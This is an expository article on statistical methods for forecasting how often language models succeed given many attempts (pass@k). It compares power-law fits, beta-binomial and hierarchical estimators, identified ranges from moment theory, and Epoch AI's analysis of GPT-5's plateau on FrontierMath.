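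*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that, for an exponent a, halving the failure rate requires 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if a is 1, ten times as many if a is 0.3, and about a thousand times as many if a is 0.1. Between one and eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra's failures on the audit documents fell roughly as k^(−0.41) and GPT-5.6 Sol's as k^(−0.21). Eight attempts are too few for the large-k formula to be reliable, but these different rates of decline are why the gap between the two models widened.

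Ignoring the spread of difficulty can make a forecast much too high, even over ten attempts. In *CurveShift* (2026), older models solved hard items in 3.8% of attempts. A simulation with independent attempts predicted that they would solve 19.6% of the items within ten attempts, but they solved only 7.0%. *CurveShift* attributes this to a correlation of 0.51 between attempts by the same model at the same item. Such a correlation would arise if the success rate p varied widely between items, with a few that a model nearly always solves and many that it almost never does. A beta distribution with the same average and correlation predicts about 10%, which is much closer but still too high.

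### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The oldest forecasting method therefore has the evaluator estimate pass@k for every k up to n, take logarithms, fit a line by least squares and extend it to larger k.

Whether an extrapolation can exceed 100% depends on what is on the vertical axis. Kazdan and colleagues tested a version that plots the logarithm of pass@k, and it sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. For example, if pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is 60%, the line triples the rate for every tenfold increase in k and predicts 180% for k = 100. They capped such forecasts at 100% before scoring them, and the method still did badly. Brown and colleagues' formula applies the power law to the negative logarithm of pass@k, so it can never exceed 100%. It predicts 85% from the same two points. The impossible rates therefore discredit the first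 version but are little evidence against Brown and colleagues' formula.

One deeper fault of both versions is that least squares treats the points as separate evidence, when the estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on all come from the same attempts. For a single task with some successes and some failures, Kazdan and colleagues prove that any one of these estimates determines all the others, so a hundred points on the graph can contain no more information than the count of successes.

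Least squares also assumes that every point is equally noisy. For a task with a p of 1% and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 points for the estimate of pass@100, which is 0 if all attempts fail and 1 otherwise. Averaging over many tasks reduces both standard deviations, but they remain unequal.

Worst of all for a long forecast, the early slope may not be the final one. Kazdan and colleagues give the case of a failure curve that is the sum of two power laws, a large one that fades quickly and a small one that fades slowly. For example, let

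R(k) = 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1.

Failure is 55% at k = 1 and 9% at k = 10. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 0.24% at k = 1,000, but the true value is 2.6%, more than ten times as high. The prediction is too low because the first term dominates the early data but is close to zero by k = 1,000. An evaluator with ten attempts per task would see little sign of the second term.

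### Fitting the difficulty distribution

The alternative is to estimate the difficulty distribution first and calculate pass@k from it. This is difficult because tasks with small p are hard to tell apart. With 100 attempts per task, a task with a p of 0.1% and one with a p of 0.01% will both usually show no successes, but the first is far more likely to be solved in the next 1,000 attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues' method deals with this by sorting tasks into bins. It proceeds as follows:

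1. Divide the successes by the attempts for each task to get an observed rate.
2. Split the range from 0 to 1 into bins, with the lowest one holding all the tasks that had no successes.
3. Choose the beta distribution (or a similar curve) whose probability in each bin best matches the number of tasks there.
4. Average (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to get R(k).

For the lowest bin, the method only requires the curve to put the right total probability below the smallest rate that the test could detect, so it does not treat "no successes" as "p is zero". On artificial data with a known exponent, the method's relative error in a was about ten times smaller than that of a fitted line. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation to reach the same accuracy.

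Kazdan, an author of both papers, and his colleagues later found that the method's forecasts of pass@k are too low at large k. The method sorts tasks by their observed success rates as if these were the true rates, but with few attempts the observed rates are mostly noise. The fitted curve therefore puts too much weight near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had designed the method to estimate the exponent and had not used it to predict pass@k beyond the attempts made, which may be why they did not notice the bias in their tests.

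The beta-binomial fit removes the sorting. It assumes that each task's p comes from a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), and that the successes then follow the binomial distribution. The probability of c successes in n attempts, averaged over all the values that p might take, is

P(c) = C(n, c) B(c + a, n − c + b) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, a standard integral available in any statistics package. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and finds the a and b that make the product largest. The forecast is then

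R(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

The parameter a is the same exponent as before, because under a beta distribution the share of tasks with success rates below x is proportional to x^a when x is small. A task with no successes in five attempts and one with none in 500 now rightly have different effects on the fit.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with 64 tasks, a uniform difficulty distribution and only four attempts per task. The root-mean-square error in pass@1000 was 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. The uniform distribution is a special case of the beta distribution, so the 0.4 figure applies when the assumed shape is exactly right.

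They then used real records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. They drew small samples from these records, forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 and compared the forecasts with the full record. In one comparison, the samples totalled 10,000 attempts, or about 80 per task. The beta-binomial forecasts were the closest for nearly every model, test and budget, and for some models their squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods. The comparison slightly favoured the beta-binomial method, because it also used a better way to divide the attempts among tasks.

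Singh and Singh isolate the error that comes from the assumed shape. They used Brown and colleagues' records to calculate the counts that a test with 64 attempts per task would produce without chance variation, and fitted the beta-binomial to those counts. The table compares the fitted model's forecasts with the failure rates from the full records, after a small adjustment for tasks with no successes.

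| Test and model | Failure after 1,000 attempts, full record | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |

The forecast overstates failure by 6% to 43% in the first three rows but understates it by a factor of about 200 in the last. GSM8K was easy for this model, which solved 126 of the 127 problems in more than a fifth of its attempts at each, and the remaining one in 13 of 10,000 attempts. A smooth two-parameter curve that fits the 126 puts almost no probability near a success rate of zero, so the forecast effectively ignores the hard problem.

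This error matters little for forecasting the average pass rate, since 99.999% is very close to the actual 99.79%. But the forecast implies that the model is practically certain to solve the one hard problem within 1,000 attempts, when it has a 27% chance of failing all of them. If an evaluator's test contains one truly dangerous task among many easy ones, a forecast can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about that task.

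A test's own errors also concentrate among its hardest problems. Brown and colleagues originally had 128 GSM8K problems, including one for which Llama 3 70B never gave the expected answer, and that answer turned out to be wrong. When they ran the official CodeContests tests on solutions listed as correct, at least one such solution failed for 35 of 122 problems. Forecasts at large k depend almost entirely on tasks with small p, so a few faulty graders can shift them more than a large change in the model would.

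### Spending more attempts on hard tasks

If only hard tasks affect pass@k at large k, an evaluator who gives every task the same number of attempts wastes most of them. Kazdan and colleagues calculate the ideal division for a simple estimator that puts each task's observed rate into the pass@k formula. The attempts for a task should be proportional to

√( p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) ).

This is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 1,000, a task with a p of 1 in 2,000 should get the most attempts. One with a p of 1% should get about 1/3,000 as many, because it is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts whatever its exact p.

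The evaluator doesn't know p, so in practice they use a cruder rule. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far. If tasks tie, it goes to the one with the fewest attempts, and any remaining tie is broken at random. The beta-binomial fit can handle the resulting unequal numbers of attempts, whereas a fitted line needs the same number for every task.

In the artificial test with 64 tasks, the rule cut the typical error from 0.4 to 0.2 points for the beta-binomial and from 17 to 5 points for the binned fit. It also helped in a harder case, where half the tasks had a p of 30% and half were impossible. The true pass@1000 was 50%, but with equal attempts per task the forecast was too high because the evaluator had too few failures to tell the impossible tasks from hard ones.

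On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the benefit of the rule from that of the better fit. They also found that the rule gives little or no advantage when most tasks are hard, because there are few easy ones to take attempts away from. Tests of dangerous abilities usually consist mostly of hard tasks. Kimi K3, for instance, scored zero out of 41 on the Chrome vulnerabilities, so there were no easy tasks from which the rule could have taken attempts.

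The rule also keeps assigning attempts to an impossible task until the budget runs out, because a task with no successes stays at the front of the queue. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their estimate converges as the budget grows, but the proof assumes that every p is above zero. Even then, the estimate converges to the best beta approximation, which may differ from the true pass@k. Singh and Singh add that when earlier results determine where the next attempts go, an evaluator who doubts the beta shape has to check the allocation and the forecast together.

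### Borrowing strength from other tasks

The beta-binomial forecast describes an average task drawn from the fitted distribution, but an evaluator usually cares about the particular tasks in the test and has results for each. Hierarchical methods use the fitted distribution as a prior for every task, update it with that task's successes and failures, and average the resulting forecasts.

Suppose the fitted distribution is Beta(0.3, 1.2), which has an average of 20%, and the model fails a task in all ten attempts. The updated distribution is Beta(0.3, 11.2), with an average of 2.6%. The chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is then about 50%. Based on this task's ten attempts alone, the estimate would be zero, with a 95% upper limit of practically 100%. The 50% estimate draws on results from the other tasks to narrow that range, so it depends on the assumption that this task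 resembles them.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, tried this approach on CodeContests and two sets of short programming problems, with few attempts per task. They found that adding an explicit share of tasks with p equal to zero, called zero inflation, was particularly informative where many tasks had a p near zero. Kazdan and colleagues tried a similar addition to the beta-binomial.

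Zero inflation fixes the fit, but it makes the forecast depend on a judgement about tasks the model has never solved. If their success probability is exactly zero, more attempts will not help, but if it is small and positive, as the beta distribution allows, the model will eventually solve many of them. Results from a fixed number of attempts may fit both accounts equally well.

The Bayesian approach also gives error bars for the score on a whole test, which are awkward to get otherwise. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that these error bars require a hierarchical model, and that its authors don't know how best to construct a conventional confidence interval for such a score.

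In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) extend the forecasts to different token limits by modeling how long a response to a MATH question will be and whether it will be correct. This gives them a predicted p for any limit up to the longest one they ran, without a separate fit for each. Using the predicted p directly gave a poor match to the measured pass@k, and a beta-binomial adjustment for the remaining variation improved it. They checked this only up to ten attempts per question, so it is weak evidence about k = 1,000.

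### Anchoring the curve at a measured point

The forecasts so far rely on the fitted distribution for everything, including the part of the curve that the evaluator has already measured. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, keep the measurement and take only the exponent from the fit. If failure follows a power law, then R(n) is about A n^(−a) and R(N) is about A N^(−a), with the same constant A. Dividing one by the other removes the constant:

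R(N) ≈ R(n) × (n/N)^a, or pass@N ≈ 1 − (1 − pass@n) × (n/N)^a.

Here n is the number of attempts the evaluator made per task, and N is the number the user will make. The evaluator estimates pass@n directly, gets the parameter a by fitting a beta-binomial distribution to the same attempts, and puts both into the formula.

For example, suppose pass@100 is 60% and a is 0.3. The failure rate at 100 attempts is 40%, and going to 1,000 attempts multiplies it by (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 0.50. The forecast failure rate is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so the forecast pass@1000 is about 80%.

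Feng and colleagues obtain an interval by putting the upper and lower limits for a into the same formula. If a has a standard error of 0.05, its 95% range is 0.20 to 0.40, and the interval for pass@1000 is 75% to 84%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 60% is also uncertain and the power law may not continue.

The formula was tested on 159 harmful requests, in twelve combinations of model, prompting method and grader. The success rate with 1,000 attempts was predicted from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The baseline puts each request's observed rate into the pass@k formula, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Almost any method that allows for small values of p should do better. The 1.66 figure is therefore more useful than the comparison, but in six of the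 twelve cases the true rate was above 97%, which made a large error unlikely.

The largest error was 6 points, where the formula predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which would worry an evaluator who wants an upper bound on what a user could achieve. Two were too high and one was exact.

Raising the number of attempts per request from 50 to 200 cut the average forecast error at N = 1,000 from 2.3 points to 1.3. Using fewer requests increased the error, from 1.7 points with all 159 to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Tests of dangerous abilities often have only a few dozen tasks, so the error with 40 requests is probably the most relevant. When the number of attempts varied between requests, errors were larger, and for short extrapolations, using the fitted beta distribution for the whole forecast worked better than anchoring the forecast.

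The same formula can run backwards, to find how many attempts a user needs to reach a target pass rate T:

N ≈ n × ( (1 − pass@n) / (1 − T) )^(1/a).

In three cases with a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues predicted that 466, 382 and 197 attempts would be needed, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They had made 200 attempts per request, so none of these forecasts extends beyond about 2.5 times the data. Over longer distances, a forecast of the attempts needed to reach a target is far more sensitive to small errors in a than a forecast of the success rate at a given number of attempts. In the example above, where a is 0.3, going from 60% to 95% takes 100 × 8^(1/0.3), or about 102,000 attempts. It takes 38,000 if a is 0.35 and 410,000 if a is 0.25, while the same changes in a move the forecast of pass@1000 by only about two percentage points.

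### The limits of checking against 10,000 attempts

All the checks on real data compare a forecast with a longer record, and the longest records in these studies have 10,000 attempts per task. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that such a record cannot measure a p below about 1 in 10,000, which sets a hard limit on how far they can test their forecasts. They add that leading developers need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

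The limit already affects estimates at k = 1,000. Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on each of 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. By the same calculation as for any record with no successes, each of those problems could still have up to a 26% chance of a success within 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh show how much the answer treated as true depends on what one assumes about these 87 problems. If p is zero for all of them, the average failure rate at k = 1,000 is 71.3%. If p is instead estimated by adding half a success to each problem's record, the rate is 67.8%. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is about twice the average error that Feng and colleagues report for their forecasts.

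The evidence also comes mostly from short problems and from models that are small or now old. A long agent task could have a quite different difficulty distribution, and checking this would take a lot of compute. For example, 10,000 attempts at "The Last Ones" could use up to a trillion tokens.

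## How much do the data leave open beyond the attempts actually made?

All the forecasts so far combine a record of successes with an assumed shape for the difficulty distribution, such as a beta curve or a power law near zero. Singh and Singh drop the assumption and work out what the record alone determines. With n attempts per task, it determines pass@k up to k = n but, in general, no further, even if the evaluator tests an unlimited number of tasks.

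### Two tests with identical counts

In two very large hypothetical tests, a model makes three attempts at every task. In the first, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half of the tasks have a success probability of 0.211 and half have one of 0.789. In both tests, the tasks split equally among zero, one, two and three successes.

The expected share of tasks with no successes in three attempts is the same in the even spread and the split test. When success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of k failures in a row is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/4 for k = 3. In the split test, the harder tasks fail all three attempts with probability 0.789³ = 0.491 and the easier ones with probability 0.211³ = 0.009, which also averages 0.25.

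An evaluator who has only these counts cannot tell the two tests apart. The failure rates start to differ at the fourth attempt, slightly at first:

| Attempts per task | Failure rate, even spread | Failure rate, split test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 1 in 40 billion |

The evenly spread test includes some tasks with p close to zero, which the model keeps failing over many attempts. The split test has no task with p below 0.211, so its failure rate soon falls exponentially.

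### Why the limit is at k = n

The binomial probability of c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n. The share of tasks with c successes therefore depends on the difficulty distribution only through its first n moments, m_1 to m_n, where m_j is the average of p^j.

The counts also determine each of these moments. For a task with c successes, C(c, j)/C(n, j) is the share of j-attempt subsets in which every attempt succeeded, and its average over all tasks is m_j. So the counts and the first n moments contain exactly the same information. Now expand (1 − p)^k and average it over the tasks:

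R(k) = 1 − k m₁ + C(k, 2) m₂ − … + (−1)^k m_k.

If k is at most n, the evaluator knows every term in the formula. At k = n + 1, the formula needs one more moment, which the counts do not contain. Both tests above have the same first three moments, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, but the fourth is 1/5 for the even spread and 7/36 for the split.

Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n, there are two difficulty distributions with the same counts but different failure rates. Their proof starts with the uniform distribution and adds a multiple of the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1. This polynomial averages to zero when multiplied by any polynomial of lower degree, so adding it leaves all the counts unchanged. It does change R(k) for every k above n.

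With n = 64, one such ripple cuts the density of tasks near p = 0 to a fifth. The failure rate is unchanged up to 64 attempts and almost unchanged at 1,000, but it falls to about half its original value by 10,000 attempts and to a fifth in the long run. A second construction changes the exponent of the power law from 2 to 1 without affecting the counts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate this exponent by fitting an assumed curve.

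### The identified range and its two ends

The theorem does not establish how much the possible answers differ. The identified range is the set of values of pass@k, or equivalently of the failure rate, that are compatible with the counts. For the three-attempt record above, the split test gives the lowest possible failure rate at k = 20, which is 0.43%. The highest comes from a third distribution with the same counts, in which a sixth of the tasks are impossible, a sixth are certain and the remaining two thirds have p = 1/2. The model never solves the impossible tasks, so its failure rate after 20 attempts is 16.7%.

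The two ends always come from distributions that place all tasks at a few values of p. For an even n, each end uses n/2 + 1 values, which include p = 0 for the upper end of the failure rate and p = 1 for the lower end. For an odd n, the lower end uses (n + 1)/2 values strictly between 0 and 1, and the upper end uses (n + 3)/2 values, including both 0 and 1. The evaluator finds the values and the share of tasks at each by matching the n known moments. Gaussian quadrature, a standard method for replacing an integral with a weighted sum over a few points, does this efficiently.

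If the true distribution is the even spread, the true failure rate at k = 20 is 4.8%, and the range for that rate narrows.

| Attempts per task, n | Lowest failure rate at k = 20 | Highest failure rate at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.43% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 11.1% |

If a model solves half the tasks with one attempt at each, the evaluator knows only that its average success rate is 50%. The model might have a 50% chance of solving every task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest.

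A result about polynomials explains how quickly the range narrows. The counts determine the average of every polynomial in p of degree n or less. If one of these polynomials stays within ε of (1 − p)^k for every p between 0 and 1, then R(k) must lie within ε of that polynomial's average, so the range is at most 2ε wide. Saibaba (2021), in *Approximating monomials using Chebyshev polynomials*, builds on a 1976 theorem by Newman and Rivlin to show how closely a polynomial of low degree can approximate a high power. Replacing 1 − p with y² extends the result to (1 − p)^k. ε can then be made no larger than the probability that the numbers of heads and tails in 2k tosses of a fair coin differ by more than 2n, which is at most 2e^(−n²/k).

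For k = 1,000, the coin-toss probability is 46% with n = 16 and 0.4% with n = 64. The range might therefore be 92 percentage points wide after 16 attempts, but it can never be wider than about 0.8 points after 64. Keeping the distance to 1% requires about 58 attempts per task for k = 1,000 and about 180 for k = 10,000, so the required n grows only with the square root of k. These results are much more encouraging than the theorem alone, but they assume that the evaluator knows the counts exactly, which would require an unlimited number of tasks.

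### Why more tasks cannot replace more attempts

Adding tasks makes the known moments more precise, but learning new moments requires more attempts per task. With three attempts each, even a million tasks would not distinguish the even spread from the split. With four, the share of tasks with exactly two successes is 20% for the even spread and 16.7% for the split, and a thousand tasks would usually be enough to detect the difference.

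*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s tried to estimate how ability varies in a population from people's scores on a short psychological test. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves that some error remains however many people or tasks there are. The error is the average distance the estimated success probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. With t attempts per task, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some difficulty distribution. For ten attempts, that bound is 0.025.

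Vinayak and colleagues find that, when there are many more tasks than attempts per task, the lowest achievable error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(t log N), where t is the number of attempts per task and N is the number of tasks. This rate applies once t is above a modest number. Going from 1,000 tasks to a million doubles log N and so reduces the error by a factor of 1.4. Doubling the attempts per task achieves the same reduction with twice as many total attempts instead of a thousand times as many.

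A small error by this measure can still produce a large error in the forecast. If every task has a per-attempt success probability p of 0.001 and the estimate is zero, the error is only 0.001, but the forecast pass@1000 is zero when the true value is 63%.

Singh and Singh agree that their theorem does not strictly apply if the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of tasks, rather than a hypothetical population of them, because each task has its own p and its own distribution of counts. But the evaluator sees only one count per task, and learning more about that task's p takes more attempts at it.

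Even sorting tasks into hard and easy is unreliable with few attempts per task. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) classed mathematics problems as hard if a small model solved them in at most 10% of attempts. They measured agreement between repeated classifications by dividing the number of problems classed as hard in both by the number classed as hard in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

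### Cases with only one answer

Some counts leave nothing open about further attempts. Tian and colleagues give the example of a large set of coins, each tossed twice. A quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once on each side. If p is a coin's probability of heads, the average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/4, so the variance of p is 1/4 − (1/2)² = 0. Every coin must therefore be fair, so two tosses per coin are enough to determine the expected distribution of results for any number of further tosses.

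The split test becomes another such case once the model makes a fourth attempt at every task. The polynomial (p − 0.211)²(p − 0.789)² has degree four, so four attempts per task determine its average across tasks. It is zero at 0.211 and 0.789 and positive everywhere else, so if its average is zero, every task must have one of those two success probabilities, and pass@k follows for all k. More generally, if the tasks fall into a few groups with a single p in each, an evaluator needs about twice as many attempts per task as there are groups to determine pass@k for all k.

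Real data can't establish such a case with certainty, because averages over a finite number of tasks are only approximate. If one coin in a thousand always landed tails, the three shares in the example would shift by less than 0.1 percentage points. But as the number of flips grew, the chance that a randomly chosen coin lands tails every time would level off near 0.1% instead of falling to zero.

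### The range on real data

Singh and Singh calculated identified ranges from Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts per problem. They treated each problem's observed success rate as its true p and assumed an unlimited supply of such problems. The ranges below therefore exclude sampling error and reflect only the uncertainty due to the missing moments.

| Test and model | Failure at k = 1,000, full record | Range from n = 16 | Range from n = 64 |
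|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With data from 16 attempts, the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts ranges from 1.5 on CodeContests to more than 2,600 for Llama 3 70B on MATH. These ratios are a poor guide for an evaluator who cares about the success rate. Llama 3 70B's pass@1000 on MATH is between 92.4% and 99.997%, so it solves nearly all the problems in either case. On CodeContests, pass@1000 could be between 22.5% and 49.7%.

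Tasks with a p between 1/k and 1/n are the obvious source of uncertainty. A task with a p of 1 in 200 fails 16 attempts in a row 92% of the time, much like an impossible one, but is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. However, the share of failures that comes from such tasks does not predict the width of the range. On GSM8K, all of the failure at k = 1,000 comes from one such problem, the hard one that the beta-binomial fit effectively left out. The range is still extremely narrow by n = 32, because the model solves every other problem far more often, which makes the hard one easy to distinguish.

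Singh and Singh then built artificial tests with nine fixed hard tasks and 119 easy ones that they varied. The easy tasks add almost nothing to failure at k = 1,000. Yet with n = 16, the highest possible failure rate was 27 times the lowest when the easy tasks were widely spread, and less than twice the lowest when they were close together. This is probably because a few moments can describe a tight cluster, so the remaining moments can constrain the hard tasks. An evaluator therefore cannot judge the uncertainty from the hard tasks alone and has to calculate the range.

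The narrow ranges at n = 64 are a best case that no actual test would match. The calculation failed for all four configurations at 16 decimal digits and for two of them at 50. It needed up to 120 digits. A real test of 140 tasks measures the share of tasks with no successes only to within a few percentage points.

For the 87 CodeContests problems that Llama 3 70B never solved, the range sets p to exactly zero. However, 10,000 failures do not rule out a p of 1 in 20,000. If p had that value for all 87 problems, the share of tasks unsolved after 64 attempts would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, far too little to notice with 140 tasks. The share unsolved after 1,000 attempts would fall by 3 points.

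When a model has never solved a problem, the reason is often that it made too few attempts. Chakma and colleagues examined a procedure that discards problems on which a model earned no reward throughout at least one of five training runs. The procedure removed 218 problems, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem. These 116 were not necessarily especially hard, since the model may have earned rewards on some of them in the other runs. Even so, the result shows that a lack of recorded successes is a bad reason to set the success probability p to zero.

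The identified range is also a check on fitted curves, because a forecast outside it contradicts the counts. The beta-binomial forecast of 8.7% for Llama 3 8B on MATH is well above the range of 6.6% to 6.8%, and the adjustment for tasks with no successes is far too small to explain the gap. On GSM8K, the forecast understated failure by a factor of about 200, and the factor is still at least 85 after allowing for chance variation in the 10,000-attempt record.

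### A guarantee for a finite number of tasks

An evaluator with a hundred tasks cannot put the observed counts directly into the range calculation. The observed shares may even be impossible as long-run averages. With two attempts per task, for example, the expected share of tasks with exactly one success is the average of 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed one half, but a small test could easily give 60%. Vinayak and colleagues note that observed counts very often fall outside the possible set, and their method replaces them with the closest possible ones.

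Singh and Singh offer a simple guarantee that avoids this problem. It uses only the number of tasks with no successes:

1. Count the tasks that the model failed in all n attempts.
2. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson limits a and b for the true share of such tasks, which is R(n).
3. For any k of at least n, report that a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b.

The upper limit holds because additional attempts can never raise the failure rate, so R(k) ≤ R(n) ≤ b. For the lower limit, let X = (1 − p)^n be a task's chance of failing n times in a row. Its chance of failing k times is then X^(k/n). Since k/n is at least 1, this power is a convex function of X. For such functions, averaging the values never gives less than applying the function to the average input, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Hence

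R(k) = average of X^(k/n) ≥ (average of X)^(k/n) = R(n)^(k/n) ≥ a^(k/n).

The true R(n) lies between a and b in at least 95% of tests, so the final statement is correct at least that often, whatever the difficulty distribution. This guarantee assumes the tasks are a random sample from the population the claim is about. The lower limit corresponds to tasks that are all equally hard, and the upper limit to a model that never solves any task it has failed so far.

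Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks in all 16 attempts. The limits on R(16) are 30.3% and 50.3%. With twice as many attempts, the failure rate is guaranteed to be between 0.303² = 9.2% and 50.3%. With ten times as many, it is guaranteed to be between 0.0007% and 50.3%.

Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 tests for each of the four configurations, with 16 attempts per task and k = 1,000. The guarantee held every time, but it was very wide. The median lower and upper limits on failure were about 10^(−38) and 41.7% for Llama 3 8B on MATH, and 0.00001% and 89.9% for CodeContests. The upper limits imply that pass@1000 is at least 58% on MATH and 10% on CodeContests, compared with 93% and 29% in the full records. The lower limits are too close to zero to give a useful upper bound on what the model can do.

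A better method would use all the counts. The evaluator would find every set of expected counts that is statistically compatible with the observed ones, calculate the identified range for each, and combine the ranges. Singh and Singh describe this procedure but have not carried it out.

### What fitted laws can still add

Singh and Singh distinguish three kinds of numbers that evaluators often report as if they were the same. A direct estimate covers k up to n and needs no assumption about difficulty. An identified range covers larger k and includes every value the counts allow. A model-based forecast selects one value by assuming a shape for the difficulty distribution. This assumption supplies the moments that the counts lack. Singh and Singh do not reject the fitted laws used to make such forecasts.

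For Llama 3 70B on CodeContests, 16 attempts per problem give a direct estimate of 15.8% for pass@16 and an identified range of 22.5% to 49.7% for pass@1000. The beta-binomial forecast of pass@1000, based on 64 attempts, is 27.7%, and the full record gives 29% to 32%, depending on how one treats the problems the model never solved. An evaluator who published only the forecast would have come close, but readers would not have known how much of its precision came from the beta curve.

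An evaluator can test a forecast by holding back some attempts and checking how well the forecast predicts them. The forecasts by Kazdan and colleagues succeeded in such checks, which is evidence for using the beta-binomial on similar tests. A theorem about what the counts alone determine does not weaken this evidence, but the evidence does depend on the new test being similar. The four configurations that Singh and Singh examined were hand-picked, so their results cannot show how often the beta-binomial fails badly.

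An evaluator with 100 attempts per task can also run such a check on their own test, by fitting the curve to the first ten attempts and comparing its forecast of pass@100 with the direct estimate. If the two agree, the assumed shape is probably about right for tasks with a p above roughly 1 in 100. But the forecast of pass@10,000 depends mostly on tasks with a smaller p, and the check provides little information about those. For example, the rippled distribution described earlier matches the even spread exactly in every comparison up to 64 attempts, yet its failure rate at 10,000 attempts is half as high.

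Verine and colleagues offer a diagnostic for whether more attempts are likely to help, but they also caution that its interpretation depends on the prior they fitted. Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators publish every forecast with the assumed model, the results of held-out checks, and an identified range or confidence region.

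## Does a curve that levels off show the model's ceiling?

Some evaluators forecast without fitting a distribution. The pass rate rises quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly, and once it has almost stopped rising, they take its value as the most the model can do. A well-documented example is *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. FrontierMath is the group's test of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

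### GPT-5's 32 runs

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, making 32 attempts at each.

| Attempts per problem | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

GPT-5's gains in pass rate shrank by about one point with each doubling of the number of attempts. If that pattern continued, doubling to 64 attempts would add another half a point and further doublings would add nothing, so Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. Earlier work had suggested that the pass rate grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, which means every doubling adds the same amount. If each doubling had kept adding 5.4 points, GPT-5 would have solved everything after about 9,000 attempts.

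Our confidence in that cap depends on how we extrapolate the last column. On average, each gain was 73% of the one before, but assuming that each gain is one point smaller than the last fits the data about as well. A constant gain of 1.5 points fits worse, though Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that very slow growth without limit is possible.

| Assumed gain from each further doubling | Pass rate at 1,024 attempts | Eventual limit |
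|---|---|---|
| One point less than the last | 47% | 47% |
| 73% of the last | 49% | 50% |
| Always 1.5 points | 54% | none below 100% |

The three forecasts for 1,024 attempts are within seven points of one another, so the flattening is useful for predicting what a user would get from that many attempts. It is much weaker evidence that a ceiling exists. The curve also describes only one setup. A software bug made GPT-5 run at medium reasoning effort instead of high. In single runs with a smaller token limit, high effort had scored 27% and medium 25%.

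Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its runs, across every model, and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. It raised this to 70% by adding one percentage point for further attempts by GPT-5, six for ChatGPT Agent (a version of ChatGPT that can use tools) and six for all the other models, cautiously assuming that none of these gains would overlap. Epoch AI acknowledges that the last six points are a guess, since most of those other models had too few runs to show a curve.

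### A hundred more attempts at ten problems

As a check, Epoch AI drew ten unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times. It solved none.

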